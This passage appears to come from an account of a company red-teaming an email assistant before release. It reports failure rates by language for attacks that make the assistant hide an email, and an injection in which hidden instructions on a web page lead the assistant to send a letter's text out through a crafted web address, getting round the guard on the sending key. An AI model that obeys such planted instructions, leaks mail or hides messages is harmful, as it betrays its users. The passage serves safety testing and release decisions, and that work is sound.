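In the adversarial test, the assistant omits the email in 26 of 3,000 attempts (0.87%). Of these, 24 are among the 1,500 Polish attempts (1.6%) and 2 are among the 1,500 English ones (0.13%). The criterion applies to each language separately, so the Polish version fails, although the product manager points out that the overall rate is under 1%. Since a stranger can also write in Polish to an English customer, the testers repeat the 1,500 Polish attacks on an account set to English, and three succeed (0.2%).

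The red team gets the letter on the twelfth day. An employee playing the dentist asks the assistant to look up a supplier, and the search tool opens a page on which the testers have hidden instructions. The assistant then requests a second web address containing the text of the letter, which appears in the log of the testers' web server. The program that guards the sending key didn't come into play because the assistant hadn't sent any mail. The developers need a month to rebuild the search tool so that it can't open addresses composed by the model. They switch it off in the meantime, and the red team spends its last eight days looking for another route but doesn't find one.

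The head of security recommends a restricted release, and the managing director, who has to sign, agrees. The company will sell the assistant to the public in English only. Polish customers have to wait until the failure rate in their language is under the limit. Web search will be unavailable to the public and removed for the partner firms until a rebuilt version passes another exercise.

The product manager asks whether the company could apply the 1% limit to the two languages combined, since the company chose the figure itself. The director refuses, because the company would be changing the criterion after a version had failed it. She writes in her note that eight days without a successful attack are weak evidence, that a determined attacker will probably do better than the planned attempts, and that nobody has tested whether a state could steal the weights. She also lists what would reopen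 the decision: a new model, a leaked letter, or a published attack that makes the assistant hide mail.
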